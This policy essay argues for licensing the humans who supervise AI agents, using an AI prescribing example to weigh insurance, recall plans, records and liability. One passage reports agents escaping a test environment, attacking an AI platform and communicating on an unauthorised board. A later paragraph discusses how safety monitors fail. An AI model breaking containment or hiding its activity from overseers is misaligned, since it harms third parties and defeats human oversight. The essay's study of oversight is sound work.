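A trial on four agents is no longer enough. They would issue 40 renewals in an hour, and since only one renewal in 200 involves the dangerous combination, there is an 82% chance that none of the 40 would. The company would then find no errors and release the update. To catch the problem, it would have to test the update on prepared cases that contain known drug interactions. Doctors' time is much better spent on this than on approving routine renewals. An operator licence is still the design most likely to prevent the harm, but its conditions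 have to be medical.

Stopping the agents is also less useful than it would be for a shop, because a shop can ask for its money back but a patient can't return a tablet after swallowing it. Some of the 60 patients will not have collected the drug when someone discovers the fault, so the company needs to be able to identify them within minutes and contact them and their pharmacies. A recall plan, with a record of which software version handled which patient, might save more lives than a faster stop button.

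Insurance is essential here because the losses fall on patients, but the usual amounts may be too low. The Cicero Institute's example policy pays up to $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. Divided among 60 injured patients, $3 million is $50,000 each, which would cover little of the cost of a stroke. If the insurer treats the faulty update as a single occurrence, the patients would share $1 million, or about $17,000 each. The bill does require companies to consider the number of patients they see, but basing the minimum on how many patients a single update could harm before anyone noticed would be better.

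The bill's rules on records have a similar gap. A company must keep a copy of each version of its software for two years so that an investigator can replay a decision, but this does not apply to parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's large language model. If the fault was in that model, the most important evidence might not exist. Two years may also be too short. A company that closes must keep its insurance until a year after the deadline for malpractice claims. In some states that deadline is more than two years, so a patient could have a valid claim and an insurer to pay it but no software to examine.

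The ten doctors already hold personal licences. A medical board could ask whether a competent doctor would have approved each exception, but for the renewals that no doctor saw, it would have to examine the conduct of someone more senior. The Cicero bill requires each company with supervised or autonomous prescribing agents to appoint a doctor as medical director, responsible for safety procedures. The appointment by itself does not make that doctor liable for what the software does. Nonalgorithmic objects that this protects the only physician in the structure from liability. The wording probably allows a claim that the director carelessly approved a bad procedure, but the bill also limits what other licensing boards can do about work with licensed AI providers, so a medical board might hesitate to act.

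For prescribing by AI agents, a state has good reason to require an operator licence, adequate insurance and a named doctor with authority over updates. It should hold that doctor to the British test of reasonable steps. It would not need to impose any of these requirements on the shop that overpaid its customers.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to licensing supervisors is that it would give companies scapegoats. Licensed professionals also make mistakes when they use AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A licensing body should expect some such errors from competent people, and suspend a supervisor only if that person had the knowledge, time, authority and tools to do better. Under this rule,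 a licence could even protect supervisors, because an employer who wanted to blame one would have to show an independent body what was on the screen.

Skills go out of date quickly. Microsoft retired two Azure AI certificates on 30 June 2026 and replaced them, according to rickhigh in *The Agentic AI Certification Landscape*. An exam on a particular agent's menus could soon be obsolete. The division of work suggested for remote assistants would help here too. The state would test knowledge that changes slowly, such as the dangers of mixing two drugs, and the employer would cover the software.

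Companies could move this work abroad even more easily than remote assistance for cars, because an approver needs only a browser and agents can usually wait for an answer. A licensing requirement should therefore apply wherever the approver works, as a test for remote assistants could. The requirement would have little effect on a foreign company with no assets or staff in America, though payment firms and insurers could refuse to deal with such a company.

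The fixed costs of licensing would burden small companies most. Brookings argues that licences for large AI developers would enrich incumbents and harm competition, and licensing supervisors could have the same effect among companies that use agents. A retailer with 400 agents can afford an exam for ten people and a compliance manager, but a shop with one agent and a part-time assistant can't. It makes more sense to exempt agents that can't do much damage than to exempt all small companies, because even a two-person clinic can prescribe a fatal dose. If a shop's agent can pay out no more than $500 a day, for example, its owner should not need permission to use it.

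Licensing supervisors could also let developers escape responsibility. In both examples, the faulty update might have come from the agent's developer, under a contract that made the customer bear the loss. In October, the AMA published a brief on liability that divides responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also criticizes indemnity clauses, which AI vendors use to shift losses to others. Europe has left much of the division of liability to contracts. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds that no replacement is expected.

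Some writers would license the developers' staff. *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a law journal article that would require a licence to build commercial AI products, and an essay in Lawfare adds accredited degrees and a code of conduct that a professional body could enforce. Engineers make the decisions that a supervisor can't correct at the screen. But hundreds of people may work on one model, so it could be hard to identify whose licence should be at risk. A simpler safeguard is a rule that a human's approval is never a complete defence for the developer. A court could still reduce the developer's share of the liability if the supervisor had ignored a clear warning.

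Finally, software may take over supervision. Anthropic's classifier already catches many more dangerous commands than people do, and some incidents are too large for people to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. More than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would have taken one person 583 hours.

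That is a good reason not to build a licence around approving individual actions. Somebody still has to decide what the monitoring software checks for, test whether it works, and respond when it raises an alarm. A company also has to keep the monitor separate from the agents it watches. If the shop's refund checker had used the same price table as the agents, the faulty update would have caused errors in both. An exam for the person in charge might therefore present a monitor that has stopped raising alarms and ask the candidate to find out whether nothing is wrong or the monitor has failed.

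### Licensing by domain or a general licence

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes subject experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who have learned to detect AI failures. Licensing by domain favours subject experts. A doctor or trader keeps their existing licence and is also accountable under it for the agents they supervise. A general licence would favour oversight experts and let them move between industries.

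The general licence has some merit. Automation bias affects both recruiters and radiologists, and anyone in charge of agents should know how to read an activity log, limit an agent's access and stop it safely. Doctors and lawyers rarely have to prove they can do any of this to keep their licences. A general licence would also cover people who have no professional body, including the ten employees at the shop.

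But supervisors need more than those common skills to approve a particular action. An oversight expert could notice that an agent had suddenly doubled its rate of renewals without knowing whether a patient with kidney disease should get the drug. The comparison with driving is misleading because a driving test works when everyone who passes it will use similar controls on the same roads, and agents' supervisors share very little beyond the software. A test that suited all of them would probably resemble the checklist, with questions about whether candidates had heard of automation bias.

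Domain licences also come with regulators who can act now. A medical board can investigate and discipline doctors, while an equivalent for agent supervisors would take years to build. California's consumer affairs secretary, Rohit Chopra, said in November that existing licensing rules still apply when companies use AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026).

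The better design keeps the domain licence and adds a short practical test for holders who supervise agents. A doctor, for example, would review prescription renewals with planted errors, and a trader would have to stop a runaway algorithm. Employer certification is enough for work that requires no licence and where mistakes are easy to correct, such as issuing refunds.

This leaves a gap for agents that maintain computer systems. Few countries license software engineers, so no professional body vouches for the person who lets an agent change the systems of a hospital or a power company. A mistake in this work can harm many people who never chose the service, and an outsider can't judge the engineer's competence. A government that wants to create a new personal licence for supervising agents should start with this work. The test should be narrow enough for an examiner to check whether the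 candidate finds the fault and stops the agent in time.
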